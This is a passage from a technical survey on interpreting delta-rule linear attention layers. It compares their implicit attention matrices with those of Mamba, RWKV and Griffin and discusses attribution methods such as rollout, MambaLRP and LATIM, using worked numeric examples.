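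More passes over the same pairs would bring the memory closer to the exact fit. In the first two-token example, where the keys had a dot product of 0.6, the exact fit would return v_1 for a query equal to k_1. The memory returns 0.64 v_1 + 0.6 v_2 after one pass, 0.87 v_1 + 0.22 v_2 after two, and 0.95 v_1 + 0.08 v_2 after three.

*Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* analyzes where this regression leads in an endless text. Suppose a layer has one head, and its keys and values are fixed linear functions of the same token vector, k = W_k x and v = W_v x, with W_k invertible. The best memory is then W_v W_k⁻¹ for any text. Once the state reaches it, corrections are zero and the output depends only on the current token. According to the paper, multiple heads, decay and convolutions can prevent this in practice.

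Even then, the weights in the delta-rule matrix would keep moving to recent tokens while the state stayed the same, as in the earlier example of a repeated fact. A changing heat map is therefore not evidence that the layer is learning anything from the text.

### Models that display a delta-corrected matrix

Three designs compute token-to-token weights explicitly, as softmax attention does, and also include delta-rule corrections. They help separate the effects of erasure from the effects of having no softmax.

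*PaTH Attention* (2025) changes the scores that go into the softmax. It uses the transitions I − β_t w_t w_tᵀ, where w_t is a vector computed separately from the key and β_t lies between 0 and 2. The weights are

A_ij ∝ exp(k_jᵀ (∏_{t=j+1}^{i} (I − β_t w_t w_tᵀ)) q_i)

If w_t equaled k_t, the expression inside the exponential would be the delta-rule weight without its leading β_j. The design replaces rotary position encoding, the standard way to represent order in transformers. It outperformed rotary encoding in language models with 760 million parameters and on synthetic tasks that require tracking a changing state.

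PaTH weights are positive and sum to one, yet each depends on all the tokens between the key and the query. Erasure has a weaker effect than in DeltaNet because it moves a score to zero, and the exponential of zero is one. Suppose two tokens share a unit-length key, w_2 equals that key, β_2 = 1, and the query at token 2 matches the key. The scores are 0 and 1, which softmax turns into weights of 0.27 and 0.73, whereas DeltaNet's weights would be 0 and 1. In PaTH, an erased token therefore nearly disappears only when other tokens' scores are large. During generation, PaTH updates the old keys in its cache but never the stored values, so erasures affect only the weight each value receives from later queries.

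DeltaFormer, which *Understanding Transformer from the Perspective of Associative Memory* introduces, corrects the values instead. In its general form,

u_t = α_t v_t − β_t Σ_{i<t} κ_1(k_i, w_t) u_i,  o_t = Σ_{i≤t} κ_2(k_i, q_t) u_i

Here κ_1 and κ_2 are similarity functions, and α_t and β_t are separate gates. Unlike in Gated DeltaNet, α_t is not a decay gate. Setting α_t = 1 and β_t = 0 and using softmax for κ_2 gives an ordinary transformer. Setting α_t = β_t = 1 and w_t = k_t and using plain dot products for both similarity functions gives DeltaNet with write strengths of 1.

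A DeltaFormer with softmax reading has a visible attention pattern, but its weights apply to the corrections u, so they can't be read as weights on the original tokens' values v. For example, if two tokens have the same key, with κ_1 = 1 between them and both gates at 1, the second token stores v_2 − v_1. If softmax divides its weight equally, the output is 0.5 v_1 + 0.5 (v_2 − v_1) = 0.5 v_2. The visible row is (0.5, 0.5), while the exact row for the original values is (0, 0.5).

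In the paper's tests, a one-layer DeltaFormer learned to track five objects through a series of swaps, while transformers did worse even with more layers. The choice of κ_1 mattered, because inverting the matrix of similarities can amplify small errors. With a key dimension of 128 and at least 128 objects, plain dot products became much worse as the number of objects grew, which fits the rank limit above.

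In a blog post, Wen, Shi and colleagues propose SoftDelta attention, which keeps the ordinary softmax matrix for reading and adds a second matrix that determines the correction each token writes. As in DeltaFormer, the softmax matrix alone doesn't show the weights on raw values.

| Property | Softmax | DeltaNet's A | PaTH | DeltaFormer, on raw values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | Positive | Mixed | Positive | Mixed |
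| Row sums | 1 | Any; squares sum to at most 1 | 1 | Any |
| Effect of tokens in between | Same factor for the whole row | Can change ratios and signs | Can change ratios | Can change ratios and signs |
| Rank of later rows and earlier columns | Not limited by d | At most d | Not limited by d | Not limited by d with a softmax or exponential kernel |

### Attention distance in Qwen3-Next

Few attention maps of delta-rule layers in trained language models have been published. The most detailed analysis is in the appendix of *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents*, where Li, Ming and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3-Next with Qwen3-235B, a model that uses softmax attention in every layer. For each type of task, they took 25 records of a model at work and selected the sentences in which it reasoned about what to do. They averaged the attention from each sentence's tokens and kept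 the 128 earlier tokens with the highest scores.

The paper measures how far back each head's top 128 tokens were and how many of them different heads and layers shared. In Qwen3-Next, these tokens were more recent in the DeltaNet layers than in the softmax layers. Heads within a DeltaNet layer also shared more of their top tokens, and even distant DeltaNet layers overlapped heavily. The paper concludes that linear attention has less specialised heads and makes less use of long contexts.

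How far this holds for the exact matrix depends on how Li and colleagues calculated the scores. They write only that they used a "mathematically equivalent reconstruction procedure". They give no formula and don't say whether the scores include the erasures or how they handled negative weights.

The average distance could depend heavily on how negative weights are handled. Suppose a row has a weight of 0.6 on a token 10 positions back and −0.4 on a token 1,000 positions back. Ignoring negative weights gives an average distance of 10, and taking absolute values gives 406. A signed average gives −1,970, which makes no sense as a distance.

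Leaving out the erasures probably does not explain the short distances, because it tends to make distances longer. In the earlier example of four tokens with the same key, the average distance in the last row is 0.73 tokens with the exact weights and 1.5 without the erasures. The finding that DeltaNet heads attend mostly to nearby text is therefore fairly believable, and decay gates would be an obvious reason for it.

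The conclusion about specialisation is weaker. If decay limits two heads to the last 200 tokens, and each picks 128 of these at random, they will share about 82 tokens. Heavy overlap can therefore come from a shared bias toward recent text, even when the heads use it differently.

Short attention distances don't show that DeltaNet layers matter less for long contexts. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that in hybrid models, the linear layers build the query and the softmax layers use it to look up the information. A DeltaNet layer that reads only the last sentence could therefore still determine what the next softmax layer retrieves from 50,000 tokens earlier.

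### The dispute over attention as explanation

Even a perfect match between A and a softmax pattern would not show whether the pattern explains the model's behaviour. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Jain and Wallace tested recurrent text models with an attention layer. The attention weights often agreed poorly with gradients and with the effect of removing words. Jain and Wallace could also often find very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

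Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights separately for each example, although a model learns its attention together with its other parts. When they trained whole models to give similar predictions with different attention, the results varied by task. They argued that attention can offer one plausible explanation even if others exist, and that whether it counts as an explanation depends on what people want from one.

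Kobayashi and colleagues pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) that an attention head sums weighted vectors, so a large weight on a short vector contributes little. In the language model BERT, some of the most attended tokens were special markers and punctuation with small value vectors. The same applies to the implicit attention matrix A, where A_ij = 0.5 may matter less than A_il = 0.1 if v_l is ten times as long as v_j.

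Researchers now commonly use attention patterns to form hypotheses, which they test by changing or removing parts of the model, as they did with induction heads. The delta-rule matrix deserves no more trust than these patterns. It shows exactly how one head combined its values in one run, but a softmax matrix does too, and researchers still disputed whether softmax weights explain a model's predictions.

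## Comparison with implicit attention in Mamba, RWKV and Griffin

Mamba, Griffin and the earlier versions of RWKV are recurrent architectures whose memory decays but is never corrected. Researchers have also defined implicit attention matrices for these layers and have tested the resulting explanations on images and text. The transition matrix, which is diagonal in all three architectures, largely determines how much of that evidence applies to delta-rule layers.

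### The weights inside a Mamba layer

Mamba runs a separate recurrence for each channel, that is, for each entry of its token vectors. The input to a channel at token t is a single number x_t, and the channel's state h_t is a vector with N entries:

h_t = D_t h_{t−1} + B̄_t x_t,  y_t = C_t h_t

D_t is a diagonal matrix, B̄_t a column vector and C_t a row vector. The layer computes all three from the current token. Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, unrolled this recurrence from an empty state and read off the weight of token j's input in the output at token i:

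ω_ij = C_i (D_{j+1} ⋯ D_i) B̄_j for j ≤ i, and 0 for j > i

This has the same form as the formula for an entry of DeltaNet's implicit attention matrix. C_i acts as the query, B̄_j acts as a key that already includes a write strength, and the product between them is the effect of the tokens after j on the memory.

Mamba derives both the decay and the write strength from a positive step size Δ_t. Entry m of the diagonal is exp(Δ_t a_m), where a_m is a learned negative number, and B̄_t is Δ_t B_t. Substituting these gives

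ω_ij = Δ_j Σ_m C_i[m] B_j[m] exp(a_m (Δ_{j+1} + ⋯ + Δ_i))

where [m] picks out entry m of a vector. The tokens after j matter only through the sum of their step sizes. Fifty tokens with a step of 0.02 have the same effect as one token with a step of 1.

A large step also erases most of what the channel has stored. With a_m = −1 and a step of 3, the existing content of state entry m shrinks to 5%. In a heat map of one channel, such a token can appear as a sharp edge, with all earlier columns dark from that row on. A strong delta-rule write, by contrast, dims only the columns of tokens whose stored content overlaps with its key.

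### Whole-layer matrices for Mamba, Griffin and RWKV

The matrix of Ali and colleagues describes the recurrence but not the steps around it. Wolf, Zimerman and Ali (2024), in *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation*, added those steps. For one Mamba channel, their matrix is

H = G Ω Z F

F contains shifted copies of the short convolution filter, Z is a diagonal matrix of the sigmoid factors in the SiLU activation, Ω contains the weights ω_ij, and G is a diagonal matrix of the output gate's values. Mamba-2 adds another diagonal matrix on the left for normalisation. All these factors keep their values from one run, as in the formula for the value convolution in a delta-rule layer.

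Griffin's recurrence stores a single number per channel:

h_t = a_t h_{t−1} + √(1 − a_t²) p_t x_t

The weight of token j at token i is √(1 − a_j²) p_j a_{j+1} ⋯ a_i, where a_t is the decay and p_t is the input gate. Both lie between 0 and 1, so the weight is never negative.

In RWKV, each token j before the current position i gets a weight proportional to exp(k_j − (i − 1 − j)w), where k_j is a number computed from the token and w is a learned decay rate. The current token's weight is proportional to exp(k_i + u), where u is a learned bonus. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to one, as in softmax attention. This formulation ignores RWKV's token shift on the values, which mixes each token with the previous one.

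Wolf and colleagues refer to RWKV-6, but their equations use the fixed decay of the 2023 version, usually called RWKV-4. An appendix covers two more architectures, RetNet and HGRN. None of the layers they cover uses the delta rule, and they do not include RWKV-7, which has a non-diagonal transition.

The formulas show that the reading token has little influence over the weights in Griffin and RWKV-4. Within one channel, the ratio between the weights of two earlier tokens is the same for every later token, because no term compares the reading token with the source. The reading token can only scale the whole row through the output gate, so it selects information by favouring some channels over others. Mamba and DeltaNet have a query that can favour one source over another, so only their rows can show which sources a particular token's query favours.

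### What the tokens in between can change

Mamba's transition matrices are diagonal and therefore commute, so the order of the tokens between j and i doesn't affect the weight ω_ij as long as their step sizes stay the same. Under the delta rule, the order can change the weight. Suppose token 1 writes with strength 1 at the key (1, 0), and a later token reads with the query (0, 1) without writing. Two tokens in between write with strength 1, one at (0.6, 0.8) and the other at (0, 1). If the write at (0.6, 0.8) comes first, token 1 has weight 0, because the next write replaces everything stored at the query's address. If it comes second, token 1 has weight −0.48.

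The write at (0.6, 0.8) also spreads v_1, which was only in the first key channel of the memory, into the second channel with a coefficient of −0.48. In Mamba, by contrast, content stays in the state entry where it was written until it fades.

In Mamba-2 and Griffin, the tokens between an earlier token and the current one can only multiply the earlier token's weight by a number between 0 and 1. In the original Mamba, each state entry decays at its own rate, so a weight can change sign even though each entry's contribution only shrinks. For example, if a channel has two state entries with a_1 = −1 and a_2 = −2, and they contribute −0.4 and 0.6 to a weight before any decay, the weight starts at 0.2. If the step sizes of the tokens in between add up to 0.69, the first contribution halves and the second falls to a quarter of its value, so the weight becomes −0.2 + 0.15 = −0.05.

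Mamba-2's single decay factor makes it easy to calculate how much each token contributed to the forgetting. If the three tokens between an earlier token and the current one have factors of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the earlier token's weight falls to 36% of its original size, and the second of the three accounts for 68% of the drop on a log scale. These shares do not depend on what the earlier token wrote. The drop in a delta-rule weight cannot be divided this way, because the effect of each erasure depends on the others.

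Ali and colleagues prove that even with diagonal decay, a simplified Mamba channel can compute the length of the current run of ones in a binary string, which a single softmax head cannot do. The channel adds one at each 1 and clears its state at each 0. Tracking parity the way a delta-rule layer does with β = 2 would require multiplying the state by −1, a factor Mamba's exponential cannot produce.

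The architectures also differ in how many attention matrices they have. Mamba has one for each channel, while a transformer has one for each head. Ali and colleagues compare Vision-Mamba-Tiny, an image model with 384 channels, with DeiT-Tiny, a transformer with 3 heads per layer. Counting each state entry separately would multiply the number of Mamba matrices by N, the number of state entries per channel. Mamba-2 shares one decay within a head, so it needs only one matrix per head, like Gated DeltaNet. Including the convolution and output gate gives both Mamba-2 and Gated DeltaNet a separate matrix for every channel.

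| Layer | Matrices for the recurrence | Signs of the weights | Effect of tokens in between | Rank of later rows and earlier columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | One per channel | Mixed | Shrink each state entry's contribution | At most N |
| Mamba-2 | One per head | Mixed | Shrink the weight | At most N |
| Griffin | One per channel | Not negative | Shrink the weight | At most 1 |
| RWKV-4 | One per channel | Positive, with row sums of 1 | Scale all earlier weights by the same factor | At most 1 |
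| Gated DeltaNet | One per value head | Mixed | Can shrink, enlarge or reverse the weight | At most d |

### Attention rollout and the perturbation tests

Each attention matrix covers only one layer. Attention rollout, which Abnar and Zuidema introduced for transformers in 2020, combines the matrices of all layers to trace how the input reaches the model's final output. It adds the identity to each matrix, to represent the skip connection that carries each token's vector past the layer, and then multiplies the matrices together. Each row of the product contains one score per input token.

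Ali and colleagues adapted rollout to Mamba by first averaging the matrices of all channels in a layer. They also built Mamba-Attribution, which multiplies the averaged matrix by averaged gradients for the class being explained. It then sets negative results to zero and combines the layers. Their simplest method, raw attention, averages the matrices over the layers.

They tested all three on ImageNet photographs with a small Vision Mamba, and compared the results with a vision transformer (ViT) of similar size. Their deletion test masks between 10% and 90% of the pixels and measures the area under the accuracy curve, which should be low when the most relevant pixels go first and high when the least relevant do. Wolf and colleagues repeated the tests with their whole-layer matrices:

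| Method | Most relevant first: recurrence only | Whole layer | ViT | Least relevant first: recurrence only | Whole layer | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 17.3 | 13.3 | 20.7 | 34.0 | 47.7 | 40.8 |
| Attention rollout | 18.8 | 12.8 | 20.6 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 43.5 |
| Attribution | 16.6 | 11.4 | 15.4 | 39.6 | 51.3 | 48.1 |

The comparison with the ViT is hard to interpret. With the recurrence-only matrices, Mamba usually had the lower area whichever pixels were removed first, and Ali and colleagues suspect that the model is more sensitive to blacked-out patches. Comparing the two kinds of Mamba matrix is fairer because the masking is the same. The whole-layer matrices did better with every method and in both directions, which is good evidence that the recurrence alone leaves out something important.

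Both papers also tested how well the heat maps outlined the object in each picture. Using the whole-layer matrices raised Mamba-Attribution's mean intersection over union, which measures overlap with the correct outline, from 54.2% to 62.5%, compared with 60.6% for the ViT. This test measures plausibility more than faithfulness, since a faithful map should highlight the background if the model relied on it.

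The same outlines were used to test which components matter. The overlap fell only to 62.4% without SiLU, but to 55.8% without the gate and 50.6% without the convolution. The recurrence alone scored 53.2%, so a matrix with the gate but no convolution was worse than one with neither. Adding components one at a time may therefore not steadily improve an explanation.

The gains on text were smaller. Wolf and colleagues tested Mamba models with 1.3 and 2.8 billion parameters on ARC-Easy science questions. The area under the curve was about 2% larger than with the older matrices when they restored the most relevant tokens first, and the output changed 10–13% less when they removed the least relevant tokens first. On IMDb film reviews, their RWKV explanations performed about as well as those for Mamba and BERT.

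### Relevance propagation

*MambaLRP* (Rezaei Jafari, Montavon and colleagues, 2024) argues that explanations built on hidden attention inherit the known weaknesses of attention as an explanation, and proposes layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) instead. LRP takes the output score to be explained and passes it backwards through the network, dividing it among the inputs of each layer. The total should stay the same from layer to layer, a requirement called conservation.

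Multiplying each input by its gradient is a simple way to do this, but it breaks conservation in three parts of Mamba. MambaLRP has a rule for each:

- **SiLU:** the gradient counts both factors of the activation, z and σ(z). For z = 2, the output is 1.76 but the gradient times the input is 2.18. MambaLRP holds σ(z) fixed, which restores 1.76.
- **The recurrence:** D_t, B̄_t and C_t depend on the input, so their gradients add further relevance. MambaLRP holds them fixed.
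- **The output gate:** the layer multiplies two branches that both depend on the input. If they are 3 and 2, the output is 6, but each branch receives a relevance of 6, for a total of 12. MambaLRP gives each branch half of the output's relevance.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues measured faithfulness by removing features in two orders, most relevant first and least relevant first, and subtracting the area under the first curve from the area under the second. A higher difference is better, and random scores should give about zero. The table shows results for film-review sentiment (SST-2), medical occupations in short biographies (Medical BIOS) and ImageNet. Integrated gradients, one of the baselines, averages gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real one.

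| Method | SST-2, Mamba 2.8B | Medical BIOS, Mamba 2.8B | ImageNet, Vision Mamba Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.007 | −0.037 | −0.001 |
| Gradient × input | −0.043 | −1.434 | −0.018 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.322 | 1.937 | 1.217 |
| Attention rollout | 0.452 | 2.241 | 2.427 |
| Mamba-Attribution | 0.341 | 5.326 | 2.676 |
| MambaLRP | 1.157 | 7.083 | 4.715 |

MambaLRP clearly outperforms the attention baselines, but this is weaker evidence against implicit attention matrices than it seems. MambaLRP holds D_t, B̄_t and C_t fixed, which is the same assumption that makes Mamba's matrix exact, so it propagates relevance through the same weights ω_ij. It keeps the signs and follows each channel's effect on the chosen output, whereas rollout averages the channels without regard to that effect. The result is therefore mainly evidence against the averaging. The attention baselines also used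 the recurrence-only matrices, and for the language models Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had to write their own implementation because no code was available.

Their ablation supports this reading. The explanation depended most on holding the recurrence's parameters fixed. Without that rule, the ImageNet score fell from 4.715 to 0.144. Without the gate rule it was 4.022, and without the SiLU rule 4.618.

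Treating the output gate as a constant was less successful. Wolf and colleagues do this, so their attribution leaves out each token's effect on the gate. When Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tried the same in MambaLRP, the score fell to 3.592 on ImageNet, and from 1.978 to 1.577 on SST-2.

### Contributions as vectors

The original Mamba has too many implicit attention matrices to inspect. A model with 370 million parameters has 48 layers of 2,048 recurrent channels, which gives about 98,000 matrices for one text. Pitorro and Treviso (2025), in *LATIM*, therefore calculate the whole vector that token j contributes to a layer's output at token i, after the gate and output projection, and use the vector's length as the score. This avoids the cancellation that averaging across channels can cause. If a token contributes 3 in one channel and −3 in another, the average is 0 but the length is about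 4.2.

LATIM's decomposition is only approximate because it applies SiLU to each token's part separately and adds the results, while the model applies SiLU to the sum of neighbouring tokens after the convolution. If two tokens each contribute 1, SiLU of the sum is 1.76, but the separate results add up to 1.46. In a 370-million-parameter Mamba-2, the average error per layer grew from 0.21 in the first third of the layers to 0.57 in the last third.

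Pitorro and Treviso eliminated the error by removing the activation and continuing to train the model. Translation quality hardly changed, with a COMET score of 83.3 compared with 83.4. An exact sum is also possible without retraining. Wolf and colleagues hold the sigmoid factor at its actual value, which gives each token 0.88 in the example, and the two parts add up to 1.76.

Pitorro and Treviso first tested LATIM on small models trained to copy a string of 50 tokens. The scores should form a diagonal stripe from each copied token back to its source. On Mamba-2, the area under the curve for recovering this stripe was 0.98 with LATIM and 0.79 with Ali and colleagues' matrices. Pitorro and Treviso call this a faithfulness evaluation, but they did not remove any tokens. They also counted the two neighbouring diagonals as correct because the heat maps showed the models using nearby positions,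 so the standard partly depends on the maps it is used to evaluate. MambaLRP scored 0.40 on the original Mamba, below the 0.5 expected by chance, although it did well in deletion tests, so the two kinds of test measure different things.

For translation, the scores were compared with reference alignments between German and English words. The alignment error rate for the 370-million-parameter Mamba was 0.44 with LATIM, 0.47 with MambaLRP and 0.85 with the hidden attention matrices. LATIM's small lead over MambaLRP may not mean much, because the figures for LATIM and hidden attention come from each method's best layer, while MambaLRP gives one result for the whole model.

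In the retrieval tests, a model had to find a number hidden in 1,024 tokens of text. The 370-million-parameter Mamba-2 was right 100% of the time with one number in the text, 57.6% with two and 33.1% with four. In one failure, LATIM highlighted both the correct number and the wrong one the model gave, while the hidden attention matrices highlighted phrases such as "number for". To find out whether the wrong number caused the mistake, one would have to remove or change it.

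### Tests from 2026

*MambaLIFT* (2026) fixed its settings on calibration images and then compared its method with MambaLRP on 1,000 others. Its attributions were more faithful than MambaLRP's for both configurations of VMamba, another image model, when the average colour replaced the removed pixels. MambaLRP is therefore no longer the strongest baseline for such models. *READ* (2026) extends attribution through Mamba's recurrence to video, using VideoMamba.

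Stefani, Parpaiola and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Human and Model Attention*, compared MambaLRP maps with eye-tracking data. They had to discard all negative relevance, because gaze data has no equivalent. On chest X-rays, the maps scored 0.82 on one measure of similarity to a radiologist's gaze, the highest of any method they tried, but the correlation between the maps and the gaze was −0.01. The classifier was right only 64% of the time, so a map can look much like human attention on one measure even when the model performs poorly.

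### Which results apply to delta-rule layers

The whole-layer construction does not depend on diagonal transitions, so the delta-rule matrix A can replace Ω. Wolf and colleagues' ablation is a good reason to include the convolution and gate in delta-rule layers too.

MambaLRP's rule for the recurrence also carries over. With the queries, keys, write strengths and decay gates held fixed, let g_i be the gradient of the output being explained with respect to the readout o_i. The relevance of token j's value is then

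R_j = Σ_{i≥j} A_ij g_iᵀv_j

Summing this over all tokens gives Σ_i g_iᵀo_i, the relevance arriving at the readout. Conservation therefore holds for any transition matrix, and an ordinary backward pass through the recurrence computes R_j without forming A. The rule may not improve faithfulness as much as it did in Mamba. A delta-rule key also determines which older content a token erases, so holding the key fixed ignores more of what the token does.

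Pitorro and Treviso suggest that LATIM could extend to DeltaNet, though they did not test it. This would be a small change in which A_ij replaces Mamba's weights on the value vectors, and the length of the resulting contribution is the score. However, the score omits the sign of A_ij, so it cannot distinguish a token whose old content the layer is cancelling from one whose content it is retrieving.

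Rollout is a poorer fit for delta-rule layers because positive and negative weights can cancel in its scores when the contributions themselves do not. Suppose token 1 has a weight of 0.5 at token 2 in one layer and −0.5 in the next, and the diagonal weights are zero. Rollout adds the two direct routes and gives token 1 a score of 0. But each layer has its own value projection, so the two contributions are usually different vectors and do not cancel. Mamba's weights can also be negative, but the delta rule routinely produces negative weights.

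Some interpretations of Mamba's heat maps would be wrong for a delta-rule layer. Pitorro and Treviso asked Mamba-2 for the most frequent words in a text and found that the first few occurrences of a word had much higher scores than later ones. They suggest this may explain why the model counts badly. A delta-rule head that writes every occurrence at the same key would move the weight to the latest one, even if the value written there contained a correct running count from an earlier layer.

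## What the matrix misses when a token is changed or removed

The delta-rule matrix A gives exactly how a readout divides among the raw values when all keys, queries and gates stay as they were in that run. A alone cannot show how the output responds to a small change in a token, or what the output would be without that token, because the token also helps determine the weights. People often use one score per token for all three purposes.

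In a typical DeltaNet layer, the same hidden state produces a token's query, key, value and write strength (*On State Reduction in Linear Attention*, 2026). In Gated DeltaNet, it also produces the decay gate (*SpectralShift*, 2026). Replacing a token in Gated DeltaNet therefore changes all five quantities, but A captures only the effect of changing the value.

### The terms that run through keys and gates

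Since o_i = Σ_j A_ij v_j, the product rule gives the effect of a small change:

do_i = Σ_j A_ij dv_j + Σ_j dA_ij v_j

The first sum is the part that A describes. To work out the second for a change at token m, let y be the query q_i after the backward pass has carried it through the tokens after m. Let p_m = α_m S_{m−1}k_m be what the decayed memory returns at token m's key, and let e_m = v_m − p_m be the difference between the new value and that old content. For Gated DeltaNet, differentiating the update gives:

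| What changes at token m | Change in the readout at token i |
|---|---|
| Value | A_im dv_m |
| Write strength | (k_mᵀy) e_m dβ_m |
| Key | β_m (yᵀdk_m) e_m − β_m (k_mᵀy) α_m S_{m−1} dk_m |
| Decay gate | S_{m−1}(I − β_m k_m k_mᵀ) y dα_m |
| Query, only if m = i | S_i dq_i |

Every row except the first contains the memory's earlier content, so the effect of changing a token depends on what the layer had already stored. The short convolution also carries the change into the queries, keys and values of the next three tokens, which adds the same kinds of terms for each.

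The omitted terms can be larger than the one A includes. In the three-token example, the output at token 3 is 0.82 v_1 + 0.3 v_2. Turning token 2's key away from token 1's by a small angle ε changes this output by about ε(0.48 v_1 − 0.4 v_2). If v_1 and v_2 are perpendicular unit vectors, this change is about twice as large as the change from turning v_2 by ε.

Changing a token's key can change another token's weight without changing the first token's own column. Suppose token 1 writes at the key (0.6, 0.8) with strength 1, token 2 also writes with strength 1, token 3 writes nothing, and tokens 2 and 3 both read with the query (1, 0). If token 2's key is (0.6, 0.8), it overwrites token 1, whose weight at token 3 is then 0. If token 2's key is (0.6, −0.8) instead, token 1's weight at token 3 is 0.768. Token 2's column is the same in both cases, with a weight of 0.6 at both reading positions.

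### Switching off one write

The simplest way to remove token m is to set β_m to zero and leave everything else in the layer unchanged. In the three-token example, doing this to token 2 raises the weight on token 1 from 0.82 to 1, so the output changes from 0.82 v_1 + 0.3 v_2 to v_1. Token 2's effect on the output is therefore 0.3 v_2 − 0.18 v_1, but its matrix entry gives only the 0.3 v_2 term.

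A short formula gives this effect for any token. Token m adds β_m e_m k_mᵀ to the memory, and later tokens treat that addition like any other content. The difference it makes to the readout at token i is therefore

A_im e_m = A_im (v_m − p_m)

The weight in A is correct, but to give a token's effect on the output, it has to multiply the difference between the token's value and what the memory already returns for its key, not the value alone. In the example, the memory returns 0.6 v_1 for token 2's key before token 2 is written, so token 2's effect is 0.3 (v_2 − 0.6 v_1).

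These effects do not add up to the output. Switching off token 1 removes 0.82 v_1, and switching off token 3 changes nothing. The three effects sum to 0.64 v_1 + 0.3 v_2, which is 0.18 v_1 short of the real output. This difference is the content of token 1 that token 2 erased. The erasure needs both tokens, so the effect of removing either one includes it in full. Scores that add up to the output therefore cannot, in general, also give the effect of removing each token.

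Deleting a token removes its decay as well as its write. With the gates from the earlier example, α_2 = 0.8 and α_3 = 0.5, token 1 has a weight of 0.328 at token 3. Switching off token 2's write raises this to 0.4, and removing its decay as well raises it to 0.5, so more than half of the increase comes from removing the decay. In a full model, deleting a token also changes the convolution outputs at neighbouring tokens and the hidden states that later layers receive.

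### A token that only erases

The matrix misses the most when a token erases something and writes nothing in its place. Suppose token 1 writes v at the key k with strength 1. Token 2 has the same key and strength but a value of zero, and token 3 writes nothing and reads with the query k. The output is zero. If a token's score is its weight times its value, tokens 1 and 2 also both score zero, because token 1 has a weight of 0 and token 2 has a weight of 1 but a value of zero. Yet removing token 2 would change the output from zero to v.

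The table compares this case with two others in which the second token writes something. A token's effect is the output with that token minus the output without it.

| Second token's value | Output | Weight × value: token 1 | Weight × value: token 2 | Effect of token 1 | Effect of token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The same value v | v | 0 | v | 0 | 0 |
| A different value z | z | 0 | z | 0 | z − v |
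| Zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −v |

The first row shows that removing one token at a time can also miss a token's contribution. Either copy of v can replace the other, so removing just one doesn't change the output, but removing both would leave it empty.

A value of exactly zero is an extreme case for an ordinary delta-rule layer, but the separate erasing steps in Li and colleagues' Erase-then-Delta Attention have a value of zero by design. Multiplying weight by value therefore gives each of these steps a score of zero, however much it removes.

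### Where gradients fail too

Differentiating through the keys and gates can still miss the effect of changing or removing a token, because a gradient describes only small changes. In the erasing example, token 2's key matches the query perfectly. Turning that key by an angle θ makes the output sin²θ · v, whose derivative at θ = 0 is zero, even though turning the key by 90 degrees would bring back v in full.

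The write strength has a similar problem. The output is linear in any single β, so multiplying β_m by its gradient gives exactly the effect of switching off that write. But the layer computes β_m with a sigmoid, which is nearly flat where its output is close to 1. At β_m = 0.99, the sigmoid shrinks the gradient to about 1% before it reaches the hidden state. Gradients with respect to the hidden state can therefore greatly understate the effect of the strongest erasures.

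Softmax attention has the same weakness. *AtP* (Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) studied how well gradients predict the effect of replacing part of a model's computation with its value from another prompt. In the language model Pythia-12B, the gradient estimates were far too low for many important components, especially queries and keys. One cause was that softmax is flat when a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. The paper's correction recomputes the attention weights with the replaced query or key and uses gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

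A similar correction would work for a delta-rule layer. If later tokens keep their keys and gates, the rest of the recurrence after token m is linear in the state S_m. An analyst can recompute S_m with token m's key, value or gates replaced, subtract the original S_m, and take the dot product of the difference with the gradient with respect to S_m. This computes the change in the recurrence exactly and uses a linear approximation only for the later parts of the model. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the measured difference between two complete runs among the values, keys, queries and gates.

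### Combining signed weights across layers

Explaining a model's answer requires combining many layers, which attention rollout does by multiplying their matrices. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) treated each weight as the proportion of information that passes from one token to another. They tested rollout on a small transformer that predicted whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. At the last layer, rollout had a rank correlation of 0.71 with the effect of blanking out each word, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. They warned that the method makes many simplifying assumptions.

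One of these assumptions is that the weights are positive and each row sums to one. Adding the identity then gives every row a sum of 2, and halving the row makes it sum to one again. Delta-rule weights can be negative, and their rows need not sum to one. In the three-token example, the second row is (−0.24, 0.4, 0). Adding the identity and dividing by the new sum gives about −0.21 for token 1 and 1.21 for token 2, which cannot be proportions. A row with four weights of −0.25 cannot be normalized at all, because its sum after adding the identity is zero.

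Without the division, opposite weights in two layers can still cancel when the vectors they multiply do not, as described earlier. Taking absolute values creates the opposite error, because it counts contributions that cancel in the model. Suppose tokens 2 and 3 both carry the same content from token 1 with weight 0.5, and the next layer reads them with weights 0.6 and −0.6. If that layer gives the two tokens equal value vectors, their contributions cancel, but a rollout of absolute values gives token 1 a score of 0.6 through tokens 2 and 3. Wolf and colleagues use absolute values to display the matrices of non-transformer models, which is harmless for finding large entries.

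Abnar and Zuidema's other method, attention flow, treats the weights as pipe capacities and computes the maximum flow from each input token. It also needs non-negative weights, because a pipe can't have negative capacity.

Setting negative terms to zero is another common choice. *Grad-SAM* (2022), which explains transformers by multiplying attention weights by their gradients, removes negative gradients because many small negative terms can outweigh a few important positive ones. In a delta-rule layer, though, negative terms are often the corrections. One of Pitorro and Treviso's scores for Mamba also sets negative contributions to zero. It measures how much closer each token's contribution brings the sum to the output, and then normalises the scores.

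That score fails in the blocking example, where eight tokens contribute −0.283u in total, a ninth contributes 0.3u, and the output is only 0.017u. Removing any one contribution would make the output longer, so all nine scores become zero and the normalisation divides zero by zero. *Contribution Weights* (2026) keeps the signs and gives each token a share of the output's length in the output's own direction. Here the ninth token's share would be about 1,765% and the other eight would total about −1,665%. The shares sum to 100%, but they become very large whenever erasure leaves only a small output.

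### Conservation without credit for erasing

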